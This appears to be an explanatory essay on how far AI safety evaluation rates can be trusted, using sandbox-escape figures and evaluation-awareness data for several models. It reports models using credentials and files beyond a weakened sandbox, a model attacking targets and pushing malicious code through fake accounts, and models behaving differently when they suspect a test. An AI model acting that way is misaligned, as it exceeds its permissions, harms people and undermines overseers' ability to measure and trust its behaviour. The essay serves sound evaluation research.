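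In September, after this and the other incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". The change was sensible, but nobody can work out how wrong the earlier judgment was, because "very low" doesn't correspond to any number of incidents. A rough probability could at least be compared with the count.

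### A 3.1% rate from a model that suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for vetted users. In one safety test, the model worked inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

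The drop from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% probably means nothing, since confirming it would take over 100,000 scenarios per model. The 3.1% is a rate per scenario, in scenarios that evaluators designed to encourage misbehaviour. An agent that faced 50 such scenarios would have a 79% chance of misbehaving at least once, if its choices were independent. The test does not measure how often agents face such situations in ordinary work.

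There is also a difficulty that more scenarios would not solve. An early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, then

test rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't),

where s is the share of cases in which it suspects one. With s = 0.96 and a test rate of 3.1%, the rate without suspicion could be anything from 0% to 78%. The two figures come from different tests, and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how little the 3.1% pins down by itself.

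The same problem affects the rule of three. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 120 would be ones in which the model did not appear to suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate when unsuspecting would be 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. Those 120 trials would not be a random sample either, and if the model sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it, the true number of unsuspecting trials could be smaller.

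A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's hacking exercise and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. This belief went together with worse behaviour, so a test could overstate how often the model would behave harmfully in real use. But the model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

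Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If Mythos 5.2 had this property, even a 96% rate of suspicion would not distort the test results.

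### Comparing models and bounding risk

Evaluators can defend rates like 3.1% on the grounds that they are mostly meant for comparing models. If two models face the same scenarios and are about equally suspicious, the effect of suspicion should largely cancel out. The results for Opus 5.5 offer some support, since awareness influenced it less often than it influenced Mythos 5.2 in the audits, yet the two had almost the same rate in the sandbox test. Suspicion would also need to have a very strong effect to explain the whole difference between 39% and 3.1%.

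According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, a falling rate of harmful behaviour from one model to the next could mean that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

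The opposing position, that no sample of tests can bound behaviour that depends on being tested, is logically correct. Imagine one model that always behaves well and another that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If every test contains such signs, the two models produce the same results whether there are 3,000 trials or 3 billion. With more failure-free trials, the rule of three gives a tighter bound on the failure rate under test conditions, but it doesn't bound the failure rate in use.

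How much this matters for a real model depends on how much its behaviour changes, which evaluators can investigate. They can give a model the same task with and without the usual signs of a test, or base tests on records of real work so that fewer signs remain. A model that behaves equally well in both versions gives some reason to trust its ordinary test results, provided it didn't recognize both as tests. Bad behaviour in any version is useful evidence. The sandbox results give a company choosing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 a good reason to prefer the newer model. To estimate how many incidents a year of use will bring, the company also needs to monitor the deployed agents, although monitoring can count only the failures that have already happened.
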